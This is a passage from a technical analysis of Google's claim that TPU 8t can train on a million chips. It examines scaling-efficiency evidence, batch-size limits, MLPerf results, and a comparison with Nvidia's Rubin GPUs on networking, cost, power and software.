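Scaling efficiency depends on the starting unit because it leaves out any losses inside that unit. If 14 superpods on one Virgo fabric run at 85% of 14 times the speed of one superpod, and eight such fabrics run at 95% of eight times the speed of one fabric, the efficiency is 95% measured from one fabric but 81% measured from one superpod. A badly tuned program can also scale well. If it uses 20% of the chips' peak speed on one superpod and 19% on a hundred, its scaling efficiency is 95%.

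### Bigger jobs and faster jobs

Using extra chips to finish the same job sooner is harder than using them to do a bigger job in the same time.

Suppose a training step consists of 10 seconds of calculation and half a second of data exchange that cannot overlap with it, and the operator then installs eight times as many chips. If the batch also becomes eight times as large, each chip does as much calculation as before, so the step still takes 10.5 seconds and the efficiency is 100%. If the batch stays the same, the calculation takes only 1.25 seconds, but the exchange still takes half a second. The step then takes 1.75 seconds, so the cluster is six times as fast with eight times the chips, an efficiency of 75%.

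Engineers distinguish weak scaling, where the job grows with the number of chips, from strong scaling, where the job stays the same size and more chips finish it sooner. Google's phrase "near-linear scaling" could refer to either. But Vahdat also writes that TPU 8t should cut the development cycle of a frontier model from months to weeks, which means finishing a given job sooner. Evidence of good weak scaling would not show that TPU 8t can do this.

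### The missing measurements for TPU 8t

Google has published no scaling efficiency figures for TPU 8t at any cluster size. The April posts contain none, and neither does ServeTheHome's account of the Hot Chips talk.

MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons, would be an obvious place to publish a scaling measurement. Companies train the same models to the same target quality and report how long it took. In the June round, Google entered a system built on Nvidia chips. In its statement in MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Results Discussion* (2026), Google praises the efficiency of training across several NVLink domains, groups of GPUs joined by Nvidia's own links, and does not mention TPUs. In the November round, Google (2026) published 10 results on Ironwood TPUs and Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs, and none on TPU 8t.

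Other companies' results show how loosely the industry uses "near-linear". CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia GPUs, trained DeepSeek-V3 on three cluster sizes in the June round and called the result "near-linear scaling efficiency". The efficiencies in the table are calculated from CoreWeave's times.

| GPUs | Training time | Efficiency relative to 2,048 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.54 minutes | 100% |
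| 4,096 | 3.09 minutes | 90% |
| 8,192 | 2.02 minutes | 69% |

The first doubling of GPUs kept 90% of the efficiency and the second only 77%, because the job stayed the same size and each GPU had less of it to do. If "near-linear" can mean 69% efficiency after two doublings, we can infer little from the term about a million chips. In the same document, Cisco reports keeping about 76% to 80% of the efficiency when it doubled the number of GPUs on language models, and does not call that near-linear.

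Smaller clusters lose less efficiency when they scale. NVIDIA (2026) reports a scaling efficiency above 97% on DeepSeek-V3 when going from 256 to 1,024 of its new Vera Rubin GPUs. That is also two doublings with the same model, though on a different chip. The company's largest entry in the November round used 10,240 GPUs, about as many chips as one TPU 8t superpod contains.

These runs last minutes, while a frontier model trains for weeks or months. They are still useful because they measure the time needed to train a model to a given quality, so a cluster that processed tokens quickly but improved the model little per token would do badly.

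### The run on 50,944 chips

The best public evidence for Google's claim comes from an older chip. In November 2023, Google ran one training job on 50,944 TPU v5e chips in 199 pods, which it believed was the largest language-model training job yet disclosed. In *Google Cloud demonstrates the world’s largest distributed training job*, Anantharaman (2023) reports that each pod of 256 chips held its own copy of the model and that the pods combined their updates over the Jupiter network. Google tested models of 16, 32, 64 and 128 billion parameters on 1 to 160 pods, then ran some jobs on all 199.

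Google measured the share of the chips' peak speed that went into the model's own calculations. The best result on a single pod was 66.86%, with 16-bit numbers. The full cluster, using 8-bit numbers for part of the calculation, reached 5.32 exa-operations per second (5.32 × 10^18). That was 27% of its 8-bit peak of 20 exa-operations per second, or 53% of its 16-bit peak of 10.

A rough calculation suggests that the full cluster lost considerable efficiency, although Anantharaman calls the scaling "excellent". The 8-bit method made training steps 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. Without it, the full cluster would have run at about 38% to 44% of its 16-bit peak, a scaling efficiency of 57% to 66% relative to the best single pod. The true figure may be higher, because the two results may come from different models and the 8-bit method may have helped less on the full cluster, where exchanging data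 takes up more of the time. Google also said it had done little to optimise the software for the study.

Several problems appeared only as the cluster grew. Starting at 64 pods, reading training data from storage slowed the job, so Google had some of the host computers load it for the rest. Loading checkpoints was a bigger problem. Each of the 199 pods would have loaded its own 1.5-terabyte copy of a 128-billion-parameter model's state. Moving all of that, about 300 terabytes, over a storage connection of 1 terabit per second would have taken 40 minutes. Google changed the software so that one pod reads the checkpoint and passes it to the others, which should take about 16 seconds.

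The time to start a job also grew nearly in proportion to the number of chips. If that continued, a job on a million chips would take about 20 times as long to start as one on the 2023 cluster. That delay would be impractical for a run that often had to restart from the beginning.

The result is somewhat relevant to TPU 8t because the ratio of bandwidth between pods to computing speed is similar. The 2023 cluster had about 25 gigabits per second of bandwidth between pods for each chip, and TPU 8t has 400, or 16 times as much. If TPU 8t runs 8-bit calculations at half its 4-bit speed, its peak 8-bit speed is also 16 times that of a TPU v5e. However, TPU 8t's pods are much larger, so more of the traffic can stay on the faster links inside them.

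No published measurement of training speed covers close to a million chips. The 2023 run used about a twentieth as many. Meta's test on 98,000 GPUs was larger, but its percentages measure recovery from failures, not scaling efficiency.

### Trillium and Gemini

*Google TPUs Series*, an online set of presentations about the chips, cites Google benchmarks in which Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU, scaled with 99% efficiency on 12 pods (3,072 chips) and 94% on 24 pods (6,144 chips). Both results are near-linear. But doubling from 12 to 24 pods kept about 95% of the efficiency, and if every later doubling did the same, efficiency would fall to 64% at a million chips. This is not a forecast for TPU 8t, because Trillium used the Jupiter network and Google built Virgo to reduce such losses. It does show that a good result on thousands of chips is weak evidence about a million.

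Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several data centres, the same basic arrangement as in the million-chip design. The result was a leading commercial model, which shows that training can work across more than one site.

The percentages that Jouppi and colleagues give for Gemini training are goodput, so they do not show how much of each normal step the chips spend waiting for data from other sites. Calculating the scaling efficiency requires Gemini 2.5's training speed on one pod and on all of them, and Jouppi and colleagues give neither.

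### Why faster hardware may not mean faster learning

Even if tokens per second scaled perfectly, training time might not fall in proportion. Each update to a model is based on an estimate, from one batch, of how the parameters should change. A larger batch makes this estimate more accurate, as a larger sample does for an opinion poll, but increases above the critical batch size bring little further benefit.

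A common approximation relates the batch size B to the critical size C:

tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + B/C)

steps needed = minimum steps × (1 + C/B)

With a batch far below the critical size, training uses little more than the minimum number of tokens but takes many steps. At the critical size, it needs twice the minimum number of tokens and twice the minimum number of steps. With a much larger batch, the number of steps barely falls further and most of the extra tokens are wasted.

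Suppose a trillion-parameter model needs at least ten trillion tokens and has a critical batch of 100 million tokens. The critical batch is an assumed value, somewhat above the largest batch that DeepSeek-V3 used. As in the earlier estimates, suppose also that the chips sustain 40% of their 8-bit peak, each step takes five seconds, and tokens per second grow in exact proportion to the number of chips.

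| TPU 8t chips | Batch size | Tokens needed | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,600 | 20 million | 12 trillion | 34 days |
| 134,400 | 280 million | 38 trillion | 7.8 days |
| 1,000,000 | 2.1 billion | 220 trillion | 6.1 days |

Although the hardware in this example scales perfectly, adding the last 865,600 chips shortens training by less than two days. A million chips process 104 times as many tokens per second as one superpod but finish training only 5.7 times as fast, because the model needs at least 100,000 steps. At five seconds per step, training takes at least 5.8 days on a cluster of any size.

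A million-chip run on a model of this size can avoid most of this waste by using shorter steps, but it then loses time to the network. With a batch of 100 million tokens, each step would take about 0.24 seconds and the run could finish in 13 hours. If the chips were at eight sites, each 1,000 kilometres from the next, the 70 milliseconds of signal delay calculated earlier would apply to every step. That delay alone would reduce efficiency to 77% if the chips did not calculate while exchanging data. Each site would also have to send more than 100 terabits per second.

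Results from a much smaller system show the effect of batch size. In the June MLPerf round, the server maker HPE trained Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on a single rack of Nvidia GPUs. According to HPE's statement to MLCommons, training first took 475 minutes. Shortening the warm-up, the early phase when the model's weights are adjusted in smaller steps, cut the time to 158 minutes, and also reducing the batch size cut it to 50. The rack stayed the same, and the gains came from settings better suited to such a small system.

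The choice of optimiser also matters, because some tolerate large batches better than others. *Scale MLPerf-0.6 models on Google TPU-v3 Pods* (Kumar, Bittorf and colleagues, 2019) lists optimiser choice among the techniques needed to train on 1,024 TPUs. Better optimisers could raise the useful batch size again, but in the example the batch for a million chips is 21 times the critical size.

### Larger models and longer steps

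A million-chip cluster would presumably be built to train a larger model than one that a single superpod can finish in 34 days. A larger model needs more calculation for each token, so the same chips get through fewer tokens in a step. It is also usually trained on more data, which raises the critical batch size.

If the model has ten trillion parameters and needs at least 100 trillion training tokens, a million chips would process 210 million tokens in a five-second step instead of 2.1 billion. The critical batch size would be about 280 million tokens, based on interpolation between Epoch AI's estimate for 2,000 trillion training tokens and the assumed 100 million for ten trillion. The 210-million-token batch would therefore be below the critical size.

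Training would take 48 days on a million chips, 225 days on one Virgo fabric and almost eight years on a single superpod. The million chips would finish about 60 times as fast as the superpod, an efficiency of 58% even with perfect hardware. That isn't near-linear, but it would make an otherwise impractical project possible.

This reply works for batch size but not for the network, because a larger model also has larger updates. In the example, the ten-trillion-parameter model's updates total 20 terabytes, and each of eight sites would have to send 35 terabytes in every five-second step, or 56 terabits per second.

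Long documents help with both problems. Anantharaman gives the usual formula for the number of operations per token:

operations per token = 6N + 12LHQT

N is the number of parameters. The second term covers attention, the part of the model that relates each token to others in the text. L is the number of layers, H the number of attention heads in each layer, Q the size of each head and T the length of the text in tokens. Longer texts require more calculation but no more parameters, so each step takes longer while the updates stay the same size.

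For a trillion-parameter model with 100 layers and a combined head size (H × Q) of 29,000, attention adds about 1% to the calculation for texts of 2,048 tokens, the length used in Google's 2023 test. For texts of a million tokens, attention takes almost six times as much calculation as the rest of the model. The chips would take nearly seven times as long to process a batch with the same number of tokens, and the network would have proportionally longer to deliver the updates. Many models use forms of attention that need less calculation, which would reduce the effect, and developers usually train on very long texts for only part of a run.

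Sites can also relieve the network by exchanging updates less often, as in Decoupled DiLoCo.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as writing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and the model learns from the scores. Much of this work doesn't require tightly linked chips, because separate copies of the model can produce the attempts without exchanging data. Only the chips that calculate the model's updates have to stay synchronized.

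If 800,000 chips generated attempts and 200,000 trained the model on them, only those 200,000 would take part in the all-reduce. The other chips would periodically need the updated parameters. For a trillion-parameter model, these are 2 terabytes, and sending them to a site once a minute requires about 270 gigabits per second, less than a single TPU 8t's connection to Virgo. Sending them less often saves bandwidth, but the model then trains on attempts by an older version of itself, which can make training less effective.

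Google's November MLPerf results include a reinforcement learning run on 640 Ironwood TPUs that reached its target score on a coding benchmark in 18.02 minutes, according to 格隆汇's *谷歌云公布了第七代Ironwood TPU的10项测试结果* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The system generated code and learned from it at the same time, and the training chips spent less than 3% of their time waiting, which suggests that the two processes were well coordinated. But 640 chips are one-fifteenth of a TPU 8t superpod, and a result at one size doesn't show how speed changes as the system grows.

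The way Google divides work between its new chips also weakens this argument for a million TPU 8t chips in particular. Gupta and Mugazambi present TPU 8t as the chip for pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large amount of data. They present TPU 8i as the chip for sampling, which is how a model produces its attempts. A reinforcement learning system that followed this division would do most of its loosely linked work on TPU 8i, and the TPU 8t chips would mainly do the work that has to stay synchronised.

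## Is the million-chip scale an advantage over Nvidia?

An April article in Tom's Hardware puts TPU 8t at 12.6 petaflops for 4-bit training and Nvidia's newest GPU, Rubin, at 35. Rubin also has more and faster memory. But large training runs use thousands of chips, so the article argues that the speed of the whole group matters more than the speed of each chip. A superpod has 9,600 chips, while the article gives a limit of 576 GPUs for NVLink, Nvidia's counterpart to ICI, so Google can build a faster system even though its chips are slower.

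This is a reasonable argument about superpods, but the headline attributes the advantage to a million TPUs, which is a total for several data centres. The limit of 576 applies only to GPUs on Nvidia's fastest links, within a few racks. Nvidia's customers also connect racks within a data centre and link data centres together, so the fair comparison is between a million TPUs and the number of GPUs that all these networks can join.

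### How many GPUs NVLink joins

Nvidia's current system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs rather than 576. Nvidia's specification page listed the system as "Available Now" in late November. Its GPUs peak at 35 petaflops each, or 2.5 exaflops combined.

Nvidia has used the name NVL576 for two different systems. The first, a rack called Rubin Ultra NVL576, was announced in 2025. Its number counted compute dies (pieces of silicon), with four in each of 144 GPUs, as heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026) explains. In March 2026 Nvidia presented a different NVL576, which joins eight racks and contains 576 whole GPUs. Patel, Xie and Nishball's *Nvidia* (2026) says this system uses co-packaged optics, which are optical links built into the same package as the switch chip.

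Some comparisons still confuse the 144-GPU rack with a 576-GPU system. StorageReview describes a single rack of 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs with 15 exaflops, but lists each GPU at up to 100 petaflops. At that speed, 150 GPUs would be enough for 15 exaflops, so the figure fits the 144-GPU rack.

Neither system was close to shipping in volume in mid-2026. SemiAnalysis reported that the 144-GPU rack was delayed by more than a year because of trouble manufacturing the large circuit board that replaces its cables, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026). Nvidia had also dropped a stopgap that combined two 72-GPU racks, after its largest customers objected to running two cabinets as one unit. SemiAnalysis expected the eight-rack system to arrive late or in small numbers. Nvidia replied, "Our roadmap is intact," and gave no details. Its chief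 executive did not address the reported delay nine days later either, according to Shilov's *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (2026).

Tom's Hardware therefore understated Google's lead at this level. A superpod has 133 times as many chips as an NVL72 rack and the same peak speed as 48 such racks. Even a 576-GPU system at Rubin's speed would reach 20 exaflops, a sixth of the superpod's 121. Cloud customers still could not rent TPU 8t in November, so this part of the comparison is between a forthcoming Google system and one that Nvidia already sells.

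### Comparing like with like

The fairest comparison for larger clusters is on Google's own network, because Google also rents out Nvidia GPUs and plans to connect Rubin racks with Virgo. Vahdat and Lohmeyer give limits for both chips. The table's peak rates for Rubin are calculated from Nvidia's figure of 35 petaflops per GPU.

| Level | TPU 8t chips | Peak FP4 exaflops | Nvidia GPUs | Peak FP4 exaflops |
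|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-up, current Nvidia system | 9,600 | 121 | 72 | 2.5 |
| Scale-up, planned Nvidia system | 9,600 | 121 | 576 | 20 |
| One data centre, on Virgo | about 134,000 | about 1,700 | 80,000 | 2,800 |
| Several sites, on Virgo | more than 1 million | about 12,600 | 960,000 | 33,600 |

Google has a large lead within a superpod, but not in larger clusters. In one data centre, Nvidia's Rubin cluster has fewer chips than Google's but 1.65 times the peak speed. Across several sites, the chip counts are almost the same and Rubin has 2.7 times the peak speed. About 360,000 Rubin GPUs would match the peak speed of a million TPU 8t chips.

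Google's network can connect nearly as many Rubin GPUs as TPUs across multiple sites, but Google makes a stronger claim about the software for TPUs. Vahdat and Lohmeyer write that Google can connect a million TPUs "into a training cluster", and credit Pathways and JAX with coordinating them. For Rubin, they say only that Virgo supports up to 960,000 GPUs across multiple sites. Enns makes the same distinction.

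The Rubin figures also reflect the limits of Google's network, and other operators can build different networks. The 960,000 GPUs would fill 12 fabrics of 80,000 GPUs each, compared with eight fabrics for a million TPUs.

### What peak rates leave out

NVIDIA lists two FP4 rates for each Rubin GPU. The inference rate of 50 petaflops assumes sparsity, which lets the chip skip multiplications by zero when the zeros follow a fixed pattern. The training rate of 35 petaflops is "dense", meaning it doesn't depend on skipping. Google's figures are also dense, according to StorageReview, so 35 is the right number to compare with Google's 12.6 petaflops.

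Real training runs reach only part of either peak. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that 30% of peak is a good rule of thumb for Nvidia GPUs, and estimated that skilled users could get 40% from Ironwood. They attribute part of the difference to how the companies calculate their peaks. Nvidia uses the highest clock speed a chip can reach, however briefly, but in practice the power supply forces the chip to run more slowly. Even in tests designed to maximize throughput, Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs reached less than 80% of their advertised peak.

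If those percentages also held for the new chips, 80,000 Rubin GPUs in one data centre would sustain 840 exaflops, and 134,400 TPUs would sustain about 680. Across several sites, the totals would be about 10,100 exaflops for the GPUs and 5,000 for the TPUs. Rubin's lead within one data centre is small enough for software to reverse. With the TPUs at 40%, the two clusters would be equal if the GPUs reached only 24%.

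The number format could also change the result. Rubin's peak falls to 17.5 petaflops in 8-bit numbers and 4 petaflops in 16-bit numbers. If TPU 8t runs half as fast each time the number length doubles, as XPU.pub says many accelerators do, it would reach 6.3 petaflops in 8-bit numbers and 3.15 in 16-bit. Rubin would still be 2.8 times as fast per chip in 8-bit calculations, but only 1.3 times as fast in 16-bit. A full Virgo fabric of TPUs would then have a higher 16-bit peak than one of Rubin GPUs, about 420 exaflops compared with 320. Developers increasingly do most of the matrix arithmetic in shorter numbers, where Nvidia's lead is larger, but they keep some sensitive calculations at higher precision.

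### Nvidia's own million-GPU networks

Nvidia advertises similar cluster sizes without Virgo. Its web page on optical switches advertises "Million-GPU AI Factories" ("AI factories" is Nvidia's term for large AI data centres). Its Hot Chips slides from the year before, which introduced the same family of switches, mentioned "millions of GPUs" (NVIDIA, 2025). But NVIDIA's *The Network Defines the AI Data Center* says that AI factories now span tens of thousands of GPUs "and soon, millions", which work as one distributed computing engine. Spectrum-X Ethernet or InfiniBand connects the racks within a data centre, and Spectrum-XGS connects the data centres.

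A factory can run many unrelated jobs, so these phrases are no better evidence of a million-chip training run than Google's are. But Google is not the only company to advertise that number.

Nvidia's hardware can plausibly support very large networks. ServeTheHome reports from Hot Chips 2026 that each Rubin GPU has 1.6 terabits per second of scale-out bandwidth, four times as much as a TPU 8t. Nvidia's presentation first showed a conventional network of about 2,000 GPUs, then one of about 8,000 that splits each GPU's bandwidth across several connections.

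Both sizes match the formula given earlier for two-layer networks, R²/2 for switches with R ports. Nvidia's Spectrum-6 switch has a capacity of 102.4 terabits per second (Dotson, 2026, *Nvidia tackles AI factory scaling bottlenecks with open rack designs*). It can serve 64 ports at 1.6 terabits per second each, enough for 2,048 GPUs, or 128 ports at half that speed, enough for 8,192. If each GPU's bandwidth were split over eight planes of 200 gigabits per second, the switch would have 512 ports and two layers could connect 131,072 GPUs, almost as many chips as a Virgo fabric connects, with four times the bandwidth for each. The 131,072 figure is extrapolated from Nvidia's smaller examples and assumes that an operator pays for every switch and fibre the design needs.

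Nvidia's one claim about performance at a comparable size, reported by Converge Digest, is that Spectrum-X sustains up to 95% network efficiency in deployments of more than 100,000 GPUs. Network efficiency normally means the share of available bandwidth that traffic can use. It differs from scaling efficiency because GPUs could still spend a third of each step waiting for data even if the network carried it at 95% of its nominal speed.

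Optical parts become a serious burden in networks this large, and Nvidia's co-packaged optics reduce it. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production With 4x Fewer Lasers* reports Nvidia's claim that the optics need a quarter as many lasers, use a fifth of the power and run ten times as long between incidents.

It isn't clear whether Rubin GPUs on Virgo get the full 1.6 terabits per second. If 80,000 GPUs shared the 47 petabits per second that Google gives for its TPU fabric, each would have about 590 gigabits per second. That is more than a TPU gets, but a Rubin GPU is almost three times as fast. At that bandwidth, the Rubin cluster in the table would wait for data more often than a similar cluster on Nvidia's own network, and its advantage in peak speed would matter less.

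### What a 9,600-chip pod makes easier

The superpod is a stronger argument for Google than the million-chip total because it affects how developers can divide a model.

A common rule of thumb for training is 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which covers the parameters, their updates and the optimiser's records. A ten-trillion-parameter model would therefore need 160 terabytes, before counting intermediate results. An NVL72 rack has 20.7 terabytes of GPU memory, so one copy of the model would occupy eight racks. Some of the traffic within that copy would have to leave NVLink for the scale-out network, where each GPU has about an eighth of the bandwidth. The same copy would fit on 741 TPU 8t chips, and a superpod could hold 12 copies without sending any of their internal traffic through Virgo.

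Developers on Nvidia hardware can work around the smaller groups with pipeline parallelism, which splits a model's layers between racks so that only the results passed from one group of layers to the next cross the slower network. But chips in a pipeline sit idle while it fills and empties, and the developer has to divide the layers evenly to avoid further delays. Ibarra and colleagues write that a model as large as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, can be spread across a whole TPU pod with no pipeline stages. Patel and colleagues add that thousands of linked chips allow many more combinations of tensor, pipeline and data parallelism than 64 or 72 do.

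TPU 8t also has more scale-up bandwidth relative to its speed. The table shows each chip's resources per petaflop of peak FP4 compute. The scale-up figures count both directions, and the scale-out figures count one.

| Resource | TPU 8t | Rubin | TPU 8t, per petaflop | Rubin, per petaflop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 216 GB | 288 GB | 17 GB | 8 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 6,528 GB/s | 19,200 GB/s | 518 GB/s | 549 GB/s |
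| Scale-up bandwidth | 2,400 GB/s | 3,000 GB/s | 190 GB/s | 86 GB/s |
| Scale-out bandwidth | 400 Gb/s | 1,600 Gb/s | 32 Gb/s | 46 Gb/s |

NVIDIA's page now lists lower figures for Rubin than reports did in the spring, when StorageReview gave 22,000 gigabytes per second for memory bandwidth and 3,600 for NVLink. By the current figures, Rubin's NVLink is only 25% faster than TPU 8t's ICI, although the GPU calculates almost three times as fast. The TPU therefore has about twice as much scale-up bandwidth and memory per operation, while the GPU has more scale-out bandwidth per operation.

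How the links are arranged matters as much as their speed. In an NVL72 rack, switches connect every GPU to every other, so a GPU can use its full bandwidth to send data to any of them. In a torus, the bisection limit described earlier restricts all-to-all exchanges to 400 gigabytes per second per chip for a 4 × 4 × 4 group of TPU 8t chips. The ceiling in a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs is 1,500 gigabytes per second per GPU.

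For an all-to-all exchange among 9,600 chips, the torus has no clear advantage, even though Nvidia's GPUs would have to use their slower scale-out network. The 20 × 20 × 24 torus in the earlier example allows at most 67 gigabytes per second per chip, while Rubin GPUs could each send 200 if the scale-out network were non-blocking. Relative to each chip's peak speed, the two rates are almost equal. Google's larger pod therefore helps most with ring exchanges and with models whose experts the developer can keep on nearby chips.

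Nvidia's switched NVLink network does not necessarily deliver small messages sooner than the TPU torus. Ibarra and colleagues say their forthcoming measurements show that the torus often has lower latency for small messages between experts, even though a message may take several hops. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) puts the latency of NVLink on Blackwell at several times that of TPU links, but no such measurement covers TPU 8t. Rubin reduces NVLink's delay by having two GPUs exchange fewer messages to complete a transfer.

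### What the work costs

A cluster with slower chips can still be the better choice if it costs less for the same amount of training. Gupta and Mugazambi claim that TPU 8t delivers up to 2.7 times the training performance per dollar of Ironwood, Google's previous TPU. Google's April posts do not compare TPU 8t's cost with Nvidia's, so any cost comparison with Nvidia's Rubin has to start from outside estimates.

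The most detailed cost estimates come from SemiAnalysis, which adds up the cost of buying, housing and powering each system. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an Ironwood chip costs Google about 44% less per hour than a GPU in Nvidia's GB200 system. Google pays a margin to Broadcom, which helps design the TPU, but Nvidia charges a larger one and applies it to the switches, processors and cables as well as the GPU. Google's torus network also needs fewer switches than Nvidia's network.

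The analysts estimated that Anthropic, the largest outside customer, would pay $1.60 per hour to rent each Ironwood chip. They concluded that each unit of useful training work would cost Anthropic 52% less than with Nvidia's GB300 if it used 40% of the TPU's peak performance and 30% of the GPU's. Part of that saving comes from assuming a higher percentage for the TPU. The analysts calculated that the costs would be equal if Anthropic used 19% of the TPU's peak and still used 30% of the GPU's, which implies a saving of about 37% if both chips reached 30%.

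Rubin reduces this advantage. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball estimate its cost of ownership at $3.57 per GPU-hour, compared with $2.36 for GB300, but Rubin is so much faster that each petaflop of peak compute costs only about 10 cents per hour. To match that, a TPU 8t would have to cost no more than $1.29 per hour.

Google can probably meet that target for its own use. SemiAnalysis estimates that Ironwood costs Google $1.03 per hour. TPU 8t's advertised gain in performance per dollar, 2.7 times, nearly matches its gain in peak speed, which suggests that the two chips cost about the same. If so, a petaflop-hour on TPU 8t would cost Google about 8 cents, 19% less than on Rubin.

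A customer who rented TPU 8t for $1.60 an hour, as Anthropic is thought to pay for Ironwood, would pay 13 cents per petaflop-hour, about a quarter more than the owner of a Rubin GPU pays. If the customer used 40% of the TPU's peak and the owner used 30% of Rubin's, the TPU would be 7% cheaper. This comparison is slightly unfair to Google because the TPU's rental price includes the provider's profit, while the Rubin figure covers only the cost of ownership. All of these figures are estimates, and those for TPU 8t also depend on its price being similar to Ironwood's.

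XPU.pub similarly expects the eighth-generation TPUs to be cheaper for Google to deploy and operate than Rubin, but gives no figures. Google's choice of memory supports this. Tom's Hardware, citing an analysis by Next Platform, says Google chose an older, slower type of memory for TPU 8t to lower its cost and improve manufacturing yield.

### What the work needs in electricity

Google gives power as its reason for spreading clusters over several sites, so operations per watt may matter more than operations per chip. NVIDIA says its power-saving design lets a 100-megawatt data centre run 40,000 Rubin GPUs. That is 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, so the 960,000 GPUs in the comparison would need 2.4 gigawatts.

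The 360,000 Rubin GPUs that match a million TPU 8t chips would use 900 megawatts. TPU 8t would therefore be more efficient at peak FP4 only if each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, used less than 0.9 kilowatts.

Google claims that TPU 8t delivers up to twice Ironwood's performance per watt. Patel and colleagues describe Anthropic's order for a million Ironwood chips as a purchase of more than a gigawatt, or at least a kilowatt per chip. If TPU 8t has 2.7 times Ironwood's peak speed and twice its efficiency, it needs about 1.4 kilowatts and delivers at most 9 petaflops per kilowatt, compared with 14 for Rubin. This estimate is crude, since Google's claim may refer to real training rather than peak rates, but it gives no reason to expect that TPU 8t needs less power than Rubin for the same amount of 4-bit work. If TPUs used 40% of their peak and GPUs used 30%, TPU 8t would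 deliver about 3.7 useful petaflops per kilowatt and Rubin about 4.2, a much smaller gap.

### Designing the chip, network and software together

There are technical reasons to expect TPUs to use more of their peak performance. StorageReview explains that a TPU's compiler schedules data movement in advance, whereas a GPU schedules more of it while the program runs, which causes small variations in timing. Google also designs its chips, networks and compiler together for a small number of models it knows in advance, while Nvidia has to serve many kinds of customers, some with only eight GPUs.

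The same specialisation makes TPUs less efficient on models whose dimensions don't fit the hardware. Ironwood multiplies matrices on a grid of 256 × 256 arithmetic units, and the compiler fills any unused part of the grid with zeros. Ibarra and colleagues give the example of Llama 3 8B. Its attention heads have a size of 128, half the width of the grid, so the main attention calculations can use at most 50% of the units. With heads of 64, as in OpenAI's gpt-oss, the maximum is 25%. GPUs divide matrices into smaller pieces and lose little speed on either model. Developers can avoid the problem by designing a model for TPUs, but if they bring over one designed for GPUs, they may have to write new low-level code before it runs well.

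Google's software is also harder for outsiders to use. Most AI researchers write programs in PyTorch, which for years ran on TPUs only through a translation layer. Google is replacing that layer with TorchTPU, which treats a TPU as an ordinary PyTorch device. TorchTPU was in private beta in September, and Google planned an open-source release for October.

The code for training across several pods is more relevant to the million-chip claim. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that this code, the TPU compiler and the software that runs compiled programs were all closed-source, so customers struggled to find out why a job had failed. Anthropic employs former Google compiler engineers and can manage with less help from Google. A company without such engineers would depend on Google to diagnose a fault in a run across several data centres.

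### Depending on one supplier

Google now sells TPUs as well as renting them. Patel and colleagues estimated that Anthropic would buy 400,000 of its million Ironwood chips as finished racks from Broadcom and put them in data centres that Google does not run. A customer who builds everything around TPUs still has to rely on Google for the compiler and the next generation of chips.

Nvidia's customers depend on one company for their GPUs too, and Patel and colleagues estimate that Nvidia sells them for about four times what they cost to make. But dozens of cloud companies rent out the same GPUs, so a customer can switch providers without rewriting its software. More than 80 companies support Nvidia's rack design, and Dotson reports that Nvidia contributed key parts of it to the Open Compute Project, a group that shares hardware designs. Nvidia has also invested in some cloud companies, which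 gives them a reason to avoid TPUs.

An alternative to Nvidia can help buyers even if they never use it. Patel and colleagues estimate that OpenAI cut the cost of its Nvidia computing by about 30% before it had installed any TPUs, because it could threaten to buy them.

Google also has a supplier problem, because Broadcom's margin is a large part of a TPU's cost. Tom's Hardware reports that MediaTek now appears to be designing TPU 8i, while Broadcom keeps TPU 8t. A Bank of America analyst estimated that having two suppliers could cut the cost per chip by up to 30%, though TPU 8t would benefit only if competition made Broadcom lower its price.

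### What the available tests compare

No public test has compared TPU 8t and Rubin by training the same model on both. XPU.pub wrote in the spring that MLPerf results would show exactly how competitive the new TPUs were, but Google has published none for TPU 8t.

Outside tests of the previous generation favour Google on cost and Nvidia on speed. In September, Ibarra and colleagues published what they called the first third-party results for Ironwood, using Qwen3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model. With 8-bit numbers and 100 tokens per second for each user, a million tokens cost about $0.18 on Ironwood, $0.22 on Nvidia's B200 and $0.28 on its B300. The GPUs processed more tokens per chip across most of the range tested, but SemiAnalysis's lower cost estimate for the TPU more than offset this.

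Nvidia's GPUs did better when they could use features that Ironwood lacks. They kept the lead with 4-bit numbers, which Ironwood cannot process at higher speed. A GB300 NVL72 rack that handled users' prompts and the model's answers on separate GPUs was about 30% ahead on performance per dollar in the middle of the range. Google uses the same technique for its own services but had not finished the version for customers.

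These tests measured inference on small groups of chips while Google's engineers were still tuning the software. They suggest that a TPU can be cheaper for the same work, but they did not use the large torus, Virgo, or the links between sites.

Evidence on Rubin's training speed comes mainly from Nvidia. The company projects that Rubin can train a ten-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 100 trillion tokens in a month with a quarter as many GPUs as GB200 needs. In July, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball described early Rubin results from CoreWeave as encouraging but had not verified them. CoreWeave had tested inference on a pre-production rack without a scale-out network, the part of the system that a million-chip cluster depends on most. The results for Ironwood also leave out this network.

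## Has anyone built a million-chip TPU cluster?

By early December 2026, neither Google nor any customer had reported a million-chip TPU cluster, or even a training run that used all 134,000 TPU 8t chips in a single Virgo fabric. The largest TPU training job with a published chip count appears to be Google's 2023 run on 50,944 TPU v5e chips. Google almost certainly owns more than a million TPUs, but they belong to several generations, sit in many data centres and do many jobs.

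### Is TPU 8t available?

Google Cloud customers still could not rent TPU 8t in mid-November, when Ironwood was the newest TPU available. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* lists all four eighth-generation systems as "Coming soon". The wait is normal for Google, which announced Ironwood in April 2025 and released it that November.

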